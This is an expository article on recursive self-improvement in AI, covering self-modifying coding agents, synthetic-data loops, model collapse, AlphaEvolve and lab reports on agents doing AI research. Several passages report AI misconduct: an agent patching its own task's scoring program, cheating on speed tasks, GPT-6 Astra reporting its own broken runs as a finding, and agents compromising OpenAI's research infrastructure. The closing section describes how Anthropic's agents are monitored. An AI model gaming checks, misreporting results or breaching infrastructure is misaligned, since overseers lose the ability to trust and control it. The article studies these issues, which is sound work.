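The evidence behind GUI0 would therefore qualify for the top level in one survey and the second-highest in another. Chen, Ge and colleagues point out that reusing a revised component doesn't show that it works better, because the gains might come from more experience or more computing power. They recommend the same kind of controlled comparison.

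None of these tests specifies what must revise the improver. A fixed program could do it, in which case the improver would get better but the program revising it would not. Han and colleagues accept such a system as recursive. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, do not, because they require the improved improver to help produce its own next improvement. The Gödel machine would do something close to this when it replaced its proof searcher.

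### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Coding agents are the most obvious candidates for this test. An agent's harness is a program, so an agent that gets better at programming might also get better at rewriting itself. By contrast, getting better at grasping does not teach a robot to edit its own training code.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies on this overlap. It starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, an agent from the archive edits its own code, and the new version takes a programming test. Working versions join the archive and can produce later versions. The language model inside the agents stays the same, and only the harness changes. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a programming test in several languages.

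Those figures show that the agents became better programmers. A control experiment tested whether they also became better at rewriting agents. In the control, the original agent did all the rewriting, so its descendants' growing skill could not help produce the next generation. The full system started with the same agent but did better, probably because its later agents were better than the original at rewriting agents.

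This is good evidence, though it falls short of what Han and colleagues ask for. The improvers kept changing throughout the run, so the comparison is between two whole processes, not between a revised improver and its predecessor. The benchmarks that measured success also guided the search. The agents could not change the parts of the improver that managed the archive and chose which agents to build on. Zhang and colleagues add that the system still depends on outside benchmarks and on criteria that people designed.

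### AIDE²

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, tested the improver more directly in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code within a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's own code. The outer loop grades each new version on several kinds of AI research task, using data the inner agent never sees, and keeps it only if it beats the best version so far.

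The main run lasted eight days. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. In two more complete runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

The improvements were the kind a good engineer might make. The original agent nearly always built on its highest-scoring attempt, so it tended to get stuck refining a single idea. The final agent switches between five strategies, and every five steps it tries a different one on its best solution. At each step it also reads a short summary of its work, plus a reminder of recent errors if there have been many, whereas the original reread the full history. This made its prompts up to about fifty times shorter on some benchmarks and left more of the budget for experiments.

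The gains carried over to tasks that had not been used to choose the rewrites. On four outside benchmarks, the final agent matched or beat the one Weco's staff had built. One benchmark involved improving a physics-based weather model, although weather had not come up during the run. The rate of cheating also fell from 55% to 32% on a separate set of tasks, where an agent could make a program look fast without speeding up anything useful.

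The outside benchmarks are better evidence than the grade, because some of the higher grade may have come from the final agent changing how its work was scored. One task's scoring program counted every test case as failed if a single one crashed, and the agent patched it. Srikanth and colleagues present this as a repair, and note that the agent might have exploited the fault instead.

Whether the improver improved depends on which part of AIDE² counts as the improver. If the learner is a weather model, the improver is the inner agent, whose job is to improve code. Its early and late versions were given the same starting code and the same limits, and the late version produced better results on independent tests, so AIDE² comes close to passing the test that Han and colleagues set. If the learner is the inner research agent, the improver is the agent that rewrote it. In the main run, that agent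 was built by Weco's staff and never changed, so Chen, Ge and colleagues would presumably put the run at their L2, despite the paper's title.

Srikanth and colleagues addressed this with what they call an ignition test. They took the best agent from the first 50 steps and put it in charge of the outer loop, where it began by rewriting a copy of itself. For comparison, they had the staff-built agent rewrite the same copy. Each ran three times for 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the staff-built one. The self-improved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, which might mean it improved faster. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because they could afford only three runs of each, and the runs varied a lot.

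AIDE² produced a better research agent but has not shown that this agent is better at producing research agents. The new agent did no obvious harm in the outer loop, though it could have.

Experiments with robots are even more expensive, because robots take time to run, wear out, and may need someone to put the objects back. Luo and colleagues found that no study of physical systems had isolated a gain due to recursion, and Zhou and colleagues found none that met their definition. The evidence is somewhat stronger for software. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, conclude that systems have improved how they produce later updates "in limited settings", but that existing work does not establish reliably accelerating self-improvement. The control in the Darwin Gödel Machine study supports the first conclusion, and the ignition test is consistent with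 the second.

### Applying the standard to a company

One objection is that this standard is too narrow. It works best for an improver that researchers can freeze, copy and run again, but most progress in AI comes from companies where people, agents, code and chips all change together. Suppose an agent makes a company's training code cheaper to run. The company spends the savings on training a better model, which becomes a better agent, which finds further savings. The company is now better at improving AI than before, but no program has rewritten its own improvement procedure, so someone applying the strict standard would miss the change.

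Several writers do count loops that include people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines recursive self-improvement as a process in which the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next, and people can be part of it. *From AGI to ASI* describes weak loops that still involve people as "arguably already at play". Yampolskiy classed people and AI working together as "indirect" recursive improvement, but added that this isn't really self-improvement while the scientists themselves remain unenhanced. That seems too strict, since scientists with better tools can get more research done even if their brains stay the same.

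The strict meaning doesn't require the improver to be one program, so it can be a whole company. But someone still has to show that the company has become better at improving AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same point that greater participation by AI does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process. A company could test this by giving two similar teams the same starting model, number of chips and amount of time, with one team using this year's agents and the other last year's. If the team with this year's agents repeatedly improved the model more, the new agents would have made the company better at improving AI.

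Running this comparison with a frontier model would be extremely expensive. A company could instead assign small research projects at random to newer or older agents, though the results may not hold for large projects. Researchers can restore a program to last year's version, but staff who have spent months with the newer agents will bring what they learned to the team with the older ones, which would make the difference look smaller than it is.

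Even a clear pass would not show that an intelligence explosion was coming. The company could pass every year while its progress levelled off, if each year's agents beat the previous year's by a smaller margin, like the shrinking gains in Chalmers's example.

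## The broad meaning: AI-made training data and automated search (levels one and two)

People who use "recursive self-improvement" in its broad sense don't need tests like these, because they require only that each generation of AI helps people make the next one. Thickstun considers this view more grounded than the fear of a runaway superintelligence. Researchers have long tried to get models to train and improve new AI systems, but he said this had brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps, Fortune reported.

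Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, makes a fuller case in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*. He starts with software libraries such as Theano, which aren't AI but automatically derive the formulas a training program uses to adjust a neural network's weights. Researchers previously had to work out these formulas by hand for every new type of network. The libraries let many more people try out new networks, which helped start the deep learning boom. In Drexler's account, AI tools now remove similar obstacles throughout AI research, from preparing data to writing code for chips, and researchers use those tools to build better ones.

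This process runs through thousands of tools, with people connecting them, so it has no single "self". Drexler expects that removing one bottleneck would bring only a small gain, but that removing all of them would be a revolution.

That fits the history of AI fairly well. According to *From AGI to ASI*, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, mostly because of many small changes. The trend doesn't show how much AI tools contributed, though, since human researchers were making small improvements too.

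*From AGI to ASI* also sorts the loops by what they change. It calls improvement through data "memetic", by analogy with human culture, and improvement through code, designs and chips "genetic". Level one is roughly memetic, and level two is roughly genetic.

### Level one: generate, filter, train

A model can learn from its own output in two ways. One is to use more computation than usual to produce the output. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess and Go this way. It searched through many possible continuations before each move, so the moves it played were better than its first guesses, and training on those games improved its first guesses. In the other method, a model generates answers, a filter keeps only the good ones, developers train the model on those, and the cycle repeats.

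In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) taught a language model, GPT-J, to reason by training it on filtered examples of its own reasoning. They started with 9,741 multiple-choice questions that had answers but no explanations, plus ten questions with worked reasoning as examples. GPT-J wrote out its reasoning for each question and then chose an answer. They kept the reasoning only where the answer was right, trained a fresh copy of GPT-J on it, and had the new version try the questions again. The final model scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, compared with 73.0% for a model 30 times as large and 60% for a copy of GPT-J trained to answer without reasoning.

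This loop eventually stops improving the model because the model learns nothing from questions it never gets right. Zelikman and colleagues partly solved the problem by giving the model the correct answer to each question it had failed and asking for reasoning that led there. They then trained it on that reasoning as if it had found it unaided, but the gains still levelled off. The filter could also let some bad reasoning through, because a guess among five options is right one time in five.

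Whether a reply is harmful can't be checked against an answer key. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, replaced human judgements of harm with about ten written principles. A model replied to prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, criticised each reply against one of the principles, and rewrote it. After training on the rewrites, the model produced pairs of replies, and an AI grader picked the one in each pair that better fitted a principle. Another model learned from those choices to score replies, and its scores guided the rest of the training. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels of harm. People still wrote the principles and labelled which replies were helpful.

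The grader can improve as well. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had Meta's Llama 2 70B write several answers to each instruction, score them, and train on its own preferences. After three rounds it beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard on which a language model compares the answers. It also got better at judging answers. The method did badly at mathematics, according to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), possibly because a model that can't solve a problem often can't spot a wrong solution.

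By 2026 these methods were routine. Chen and colleagues describe improvement against a fixed, external evaluator as industrial practice. They find that self-training works where a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and gets worse where it can't. Training used to consist mainly of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict human text. *From AGI to ASI* reports that later stages, which often use synthetic tasks, have started to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more.

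### What gets past the checker

Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions to programming problems, and 30% are correct. A checker accepts all the correct solutions and 5% of the incorrect ones. The training set then contains 300 correct solutions and 35 incorrect ones, so about 10% of it is incorrect, compared with 70% before filtering.

If training raises the success rate to 60%, the next batch will be cleaner. But developers usually want to move on to harder problems, where the success rate might be only 2%.

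| Share of solutions that are correct | Good solutions kept | Bad solutions kept | Share of training set that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 600 | 20 | 3% |
| 30% | 300 | 35 | 10% |
| 2% | 20 | 49 | 71% |

The checker has the same error rate in every row, but most of the answers it accepts on the hardest problems are wrong. A loop that keeps moving to harder problems therefore needs a better checker as well as a better model.

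Each of the 35 bad solutions contains a mistake that the checker can't detect, so training on them teaches the model to make that kind of mistake more often. The 5% could easily become 8% in the next round.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, used a simple statistical model to study repeated training on synthetic data filtered by a checker. Filtering helps at first, but over many rounds the trained model drifts towards the checker's own estimates, so the gains level off and may reverse if the checker is biased. A stricter checker changes the speed of this drift but not its endpoint.

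Another experiment used a small program that generates images of handwritten digits. The program started from 500 real images and then trained for 40 rounds on its own output. With a checker, its digits looked about as good as those of a program trained on all 60,000 real images in the collection. Without one, they became badly distorted. No new real images were added, so the extra information came from the checker.

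In mathematics and programming, the checker can be a proof checker or a set of tests, which may be close to perfect, so the loop can improve the model a lot before reaching its limit. A model that learns to write essays from another model's grades will reach its limit much sooner. Still, *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a filtered set of synthetic data gave better results than training on the full human-written set.

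### Model collapse

Training a model on unfiltered AI output can make it worse, an effect called model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment. The researchers trained OPT-125m, a small Meta language model, on Wikipedia text. The model then wrote a continuation for every passage, and the next generation trained only on those continuations. Over several generations, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

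When AI models train on text written by earlier models, rare topics disappear first. Suppose one real sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and each model trains on 1,000 sentences generated by the previous one. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. A model whose training data never mentions the disease won't mention it, so later models won't either. Each model also adds errors, which the next model learns as facts.

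When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, took this further by comparing two ways of handling data. In one, each generation's output replaced the previous training set. In the other, it joined a growing pile that included the original data. They trained small language models on children's stories, and the error rose with every generation when they replaced the data but stayed level or fell when they let it accumulate. A growing pile of purely synthetic stories still made the models worse, though more slowly, so keeping the originals mattered. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories, so the experiment contained no human writing at all.)

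They also proved a version of this for simple linear models. If new data replace old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so after ten generations the total is ten times the first generation's error. If data accumulate, the tenth generation's output is only a tenth of the data, and the error it adds is a hundredth as large as the first's. The total is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, which never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error, however many generations follow. Real networks don't always behave this way. With pictures of faces, accumulating the data slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it.

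Researchers disagree about whether mixing in real data prevents model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists despite the mixing, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of the term. In one study of image generation, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the study called this collapse because performance had fallen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues said it wasn't collapse because the fall had stopped.

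Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation study, and his co-authors argue that the catastrophic predictions mostly assume developers delete all their real data after every generation, which developers have no reason to do. The loss of rare material is a more realistic worry, and it can go unnoticed in an average score.

The largest of these experiments suggests that the kind of synthetic data matters a great deal. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of data. The best mixtures were one-third web text rephrased by a model and two-thirds ordinary web text. With large amounts of data, models trained on these mixtures reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text gave no speedup. Training only on textbooks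 written entirely by a model gave notably worse results, and mixtures containing such textbooks showed some signs of collapse. The study covered only one generation of training on synthetic data, so it can't show what happens in later generations.

They also found that larger models didn't reliably write better training data than a model with about 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. If a better model doesn't produce better data, rephrasing gives a one-off gain rather than one that builds on itself. Filtered solutions are different because a better model can solve problems that its predecessor couldn't, and each of those solutions is new training material.

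### Level two: searching for better designs

At level two, AI changes the system's design instead of its data. An early example is neural architecture search, which became popular in the late 2010s. People list the types of layer that a network may contain and the ways they may connect. A search program picks a combination, trains it, scores it, and uses the score to decide what to try next. Ten layers with five options each give almost ten million combinations, far more than anyone could test by hand. But the program can only choose from the options people list, so a search limited to older layer types would never have found the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

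AlphaEvolve has far more options to choose from because it searches through programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. AlphaEvolve picks programs from its database to include in prompts, and Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code. The system runs and scores each new version, then adds only the best correct ones to the database. It also preserves some variety so the search doesn't settle too early on one idea.

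Google has used the results in its own AI development. The first three rows below come from Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), and the last two come from its report on the system's first year, *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

| What AlphaEvolve improved | Gain |
|---|---|
| A matrix multiplication routine used in training Gemini | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
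| FlashAttention, a routine used in many transformers | Up to 32.5% faster |
| Scheduling in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of the company's computing power |
| Rules for what a computer keeps in fast memory | Two days' work instead of months |
| A large model at Klarna, a payments company | Training twice as fast |

The first row is a genuine loop because Gemini writes AlphaEvolve's proposals, but its effect is small. If speeding up the routine by 23% saved only 1% of the training time, the routine can't have taken much more than 5% of that time, so even making it instantaneous would have saved only about 5%. Computing needs were already falling about threefold a year, and at that rate a 1% saving equals roughly three days of ordinary progress. Google DeepMind's post includes no measurement of whether the faster training led to a better AlphaEvolve.

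Klarna's gain was far bigger, probably because fewer people had already spent years optimizing its code. The time saved may matter more to Google than the 1%, since experts used to take weeks to improve a routine like this and AlphaEvolve takes days. By May 2026 Google was regularly using the system in designing its next AI chips, and by July it was generally available to outside customers, according to an update to a post by Google Cloud's Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). Other groups have built similar systems. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites the open-source OpenEvolve and CodeEvolve, as well as KernelFoundry, which optimizes code for graphics chips.

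People still make some of the decisions in automated search, as a project described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) shows. Google's researchers used AlphaEvolve to look for better probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, for instance to detect misuse.

| Decision | Who made it | What they chose |
|---|---|---|
| What to work on | People | Better probes for Gemini |
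| Where to start | People | A short script with a simple probe |
| What counts as better | People | Lower error on a set of test examples |
| Which changes to try | AlphaEvolve | Many new probe designs |
| Which results to keep using | People | Two designs, one from early in the search and one from the end |

The search closed about half the gap in error between the starting probe and the best possible performance. The researchers advised others to track measures that AlphaEvolve isn't trying to improve, and to make the scoring as robust as possible, because a long search has many chances to exploit flaws in it.

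Setting these limits can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts worked for many months to discover which constraints and rewards would steer it towards valid solutions. Google DeepMind had said in 2025 that it set up most of its mathematical experiments in hours. These reports are compatible because some problems have an obvious score and others don't, and an expert may need to see several wrong answers before knowing what to ask for.

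### Do compilers count too?

Some critics accept these facts but reject the name "recursive self-improvement". Pickering (2026), in *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement*, calls the process "assisted optimization", because people choose the objectives, select the data and define the training loop. He is right that people do this at levels one and two, but the broad meaning does not require AI to do it. He also argues that loops drift unless they keep receiving good data from outside. This claim is too strong for mathematics and code, where a proof checker or tests can correct the model without anyone writing new examples.

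An objection that is harder to answer is that the broad meaning includes too much. For more than half a century, programmers have used compilers, which turn code into instructions for a chip, to build better compilers. Engineers also design new chips with software that runs on older ones. AI development depends on both. Drexler's own opening example, the software that derives formulas for training, does no learning. If all of this counts, recursive self-improvement began long before anyone had a useful AI system, and the term describes most of the history of computing.

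Supporters of the broad meaning could require the tool to be AI, but that requirement would look arbitrary. *From AGI to ASI* includes automated tuning of training settings among its weak loops, and some tuning programs are no more intelligent than a compiler.

A better reply is that a compiler doesn't automatically get better at compiling when AI improves, whereas a better language model can give more help with the next model because it writes better code and solves harder problems. It can also help with steps that its predecessor couldn't do. Compilers may become part of the same loop, since AlphaEvolve has already suggested compiler strategies that cut the storage Google's software needs by nearly 9%.

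This reply makes the broad meaning more useful but also narrower. A method now counts only if better AI makes it work better, which can be checked one method at a time. Training on filtered solutions counts, as long as the checker can still tell good solutions from bad ones as the models improve. Rephrasing web pages may not count, because a small model seems to do it about as well as a large one, and in that respect it is more like a compiler.

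## AI agents that run research under human direction (level three)

By that standard, AI agents that write code and run experiments are part of a real loop, because newer models do this work far better than older ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), on how the company's own researchers use agents, describes what agents have contributed to "our progress toward RSI". Anthropic uses the term more strictly, but according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic Studies AI-Driven R&D Speedup, Recursive Improvement*, its researchers also report early signs of "recursive improvement", meaning that AI is speeding up AI research.

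Others think "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) is too grand a name for what is only faster engineering. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) read OpenAI's account as showing that the use of coding agents had grown rapidly there in 2026, as it had almost everywhere else, and joked that RSI was the company's "new AGI" (artificial general intelligence, OpenAI's older goal). On this view, people are still improving AI themselves, with better tools.

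Both sides accept that agents now do a lot of the research work. They disagree about how much the remaining work matters, so it helps to know which parts of research the agents do well and which they do badly.

### A research loop on a small scale

The run of roughly 700 attempts mentioned earlier came from autoresearch, a program that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released in March 2026. A person writes instructions in a text file. A coding agent then changes the code that trains a small language model, runs the training, and keeps the change if it helped. The agent then tries another change, without needing a person to step in.

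Karpathy's agent worked for two days, Fortune (2026) reported. It averaged about one experiment every four minutes, a pace that would be impossible with a frontier model. Karpathy then tried the 20 successful changes on a larger model. He also ran a version on eight high-end chips, and that version had kept 29 changes after 276 experiments, according to Garry's List.

Testing the changes on a larger model was an important check, because with 700 attempts, some useless changes will appear to help by luck. If a useless change has a 1% chance of appearing to help, 680 of them will produce about seven false successes. The 11% gain on the larger model shows that at least some of the changes helped, but Karpathy applied all 20 together, so a few of them may do nothing.

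Autoresearch is close to the line between levels two and three. AlphaEvolve also changes code and keeps what scores well, but a fixed program chooses which earlier versions to build on. Karpathy's agent reads its own results and decides what to try next, as a researcher would. The run wasn't recursive in the strict sense, though, because the agent improved the training of a small model that played no part in the research. The agent was no better at research on the second day than on the first, except that it had a longer record of what it had already tried.

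### Experiments with a fixed goal

The code-speedup test that Anthropic runs on every new model is a similar loop. Claude's speedup on it rose from about threefold to about 52-fold in eleven months. The comparison with people is looser than the one between models, because the skilled researcher's fourfold speedup came from one day's work, and the same researcher might get much further in a month.

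In that test, Claude only has to make existing code faster. In April 2026, Anthropic published the results of a project in which agents also had to come up with the ideas. Several agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, shared their findings and tried again.

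The project measured how much of the gap each method closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%. For example, if the weak supervisor had 60% accuracy and the strong model trained on correct answers had 80%, the strong model would have reached 64.6% with the researchers' methods and 79.4% with the agents' methods.

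However, the agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working a normal week put in about 80. So the result doesn't show that an agent does better research than a person hour for hour. But a company can add agent hours cheaply. The computing cost about $18,000, or $22.50 per hour of agent work, which is probably well below what an AI researcher costs.

A more serious problem is that the agents' result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the agents, which were working to raise a single score, may have found a method that worked mainly in that setup. A researcher who cared about supervising real models would want to know early whether the method had this limitation, and might change direction if it did.

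Evidence from everyday engineering is less tidy. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic would normally expect this to take two or three days. On Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months before. Another Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and the mix of tasks changes over time, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain.

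Agents can also work for longer without help. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures software tasks by how long they take a person and finds the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. Anthropic reports that this length rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later.

### Choosing the next step

Testing whether an AI can choose a good direction is harder, because nobody finds out where the other directions would have led. Anthropic tried to get round this using records of sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers and Claude investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a model had scored badly on a benchmark. In 129 of these sessions, it found that the researcher had taken a detour that sent the work off course for a while. Various Claude models then saw only the work up to that detour and suggested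 what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher had gone wrong, so a model could often win by suggesting any other sensible step, and the results don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. On a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

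The combined result depends on how often researchers go wrong. If one decision in ten is a detour, a model with these scores that made every decision would improve on the researcher about 24% of the time (64% of the tenth that are detours plus 20% of the rest). It would be more useful as a second opinion, but only if the researcher could tell when to follow it, and researchers who take that many detours can't reliably spot them.

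The comparison between models is again the more useful part. The rise from 51% to 64% means the newer model did better on about 17 more of the 129 moments. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the other tests. The judge is a weakness, because it had information about what followed the researcher's choice but had to predict what would have followed the model's suggestion. It might also be biased towards suggestions from another Claude model. Anthropic used the second set of moments to check for that bias, and because the judge usually rated the human's choice higher there, the bias can't be very strong.

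Epoch AI, which is outside the companies, has tested models' judgement by giving them its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders judged the output by the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

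When GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment on other models, it gave them too few tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A lab that let agents act on their own results could spend weeks following up a finding like that.

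Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met Epoch's standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. That gap is a good reason not to judge research ability from benchmarks alone. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

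Epoch studies AI and doesn't build it, so some of these tasks have little to do with training a model. A lab can tolerate an agent that designs cluttered charts, but noticing that an experiment was set up wrongly and recognising which result is important matter just as much in a lab as at Epoch. Agents can also be quite useful without passing, because a draft that meets most of the standard can still save time if someone competent checks it. Models do sometimes meet the full standard. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

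### How Anthropic counted 26%

Anthropic's figure of 26% is an attempt to measure how much of a lab's research is done by agents, which tests on selected tasks can't show. Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does the whole task without people. Claude "leads" a task at AL4, which means it works from a high-level prompt under supervision.

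| Claude's part in the work | Share of Anthropic's model R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Works with no people involved | None |
| Leads, under supervision | About 26% |
| Collaborates, doing large chunks under close direction | About 65% |
| Does less than that, or nothing | Under 10% |

*Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) combines the second and third rows and reports that Claude collaborates on about 90% of the work.

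IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic did the count. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most specific level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude assigned the level of automation.

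Claude led less than 1% of the work in February, so nearly all of the 26% appeared within six months. The method may exaggerate Claude's role somewhat, but an error that stayed about the same from month to month wouldn't produce a rise like that.

The level itself is less certain. Claude did both the investigating and the grading, and Epoch found that models overrate their own output, which is a reason to have people check a sample. The estimate also depends on how tasks are divided and weighted. Restarting a failed job and deciding what the next model should look like are both tasks, but the second matters far more.

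By definition, a person writes the high-level prompt for AL4 work and so still chooses the task. Even if the AL4 share reached 100%, the company would still be at level three on the ladder. A move to level four would show up in the AL5 share, which was zero in August.

### OpenAI's research intern

In 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and on September 6 it announced that it had met that goal. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the company's GPT-6 Astra model was the intern he had wanted, according to Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

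According to OpenAI's data, its typical researcher used coding agents only a little at the start of 2026. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 worth. Agents ran for about 25 hours for every eight-hour day a person worked. As recently as May, agents had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked.

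An hour of agent time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's time, and if four agents work in parallel on one problem, the hours of all four count. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had far more computing power than the year before, which would have raised the number anyway. Attendance at office hours may be better evidence. Some OpenAI teams used to hold them to help researchers whose experiments had broken, but fewer people came during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

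The success figures fit the word "intern" quite well. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's definition allows for this, since the intern works under direction, and someone who can do a few days' work with occasional correction is useful. But people were still closely involved. The true success rate may also be lower than OpenAI's charts show, since they leave out tasks whose outcome its classifier couldn't determine. Exploratory research is probably overrepresented among those tasks. However, the success data end in July and may not capture much of what GPT-6 Astra can do.

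OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using Epoch's list of the tasks in AI research. Every type had grown since January, with large increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny share of the tokens. But tokens are a poor measure of planning, since a decision to drop a project takes one sentence and the project's code might take a million tokens. People also spend most of their words and hours on work other than planning. OpenAI's statement that people set the research priorities is better evidence that they still do the planning.

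Outsiders can check very little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary" releases by companies. METR was able to check much more than most. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

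### What people still decide

Anthropic and OpenAI give similar accounts of the work they haven't handed over to AI. Anthropic says people are better than AI at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach. OpenAI says its people set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

Humans have used their power to pause AI work. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that its training runs used and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while staff tightened security.

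For most of what an agent does, "under human direction" means that a person set the goal and will look at the outcome, not that anyone supervises it closely. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August, Huamani reports, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Monitoring software blocked roughly one action in 47,000. Other software reviewed finished work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to people, according to IT之家. Staff also see the agents' work in other ways, such as when they review code or read results.

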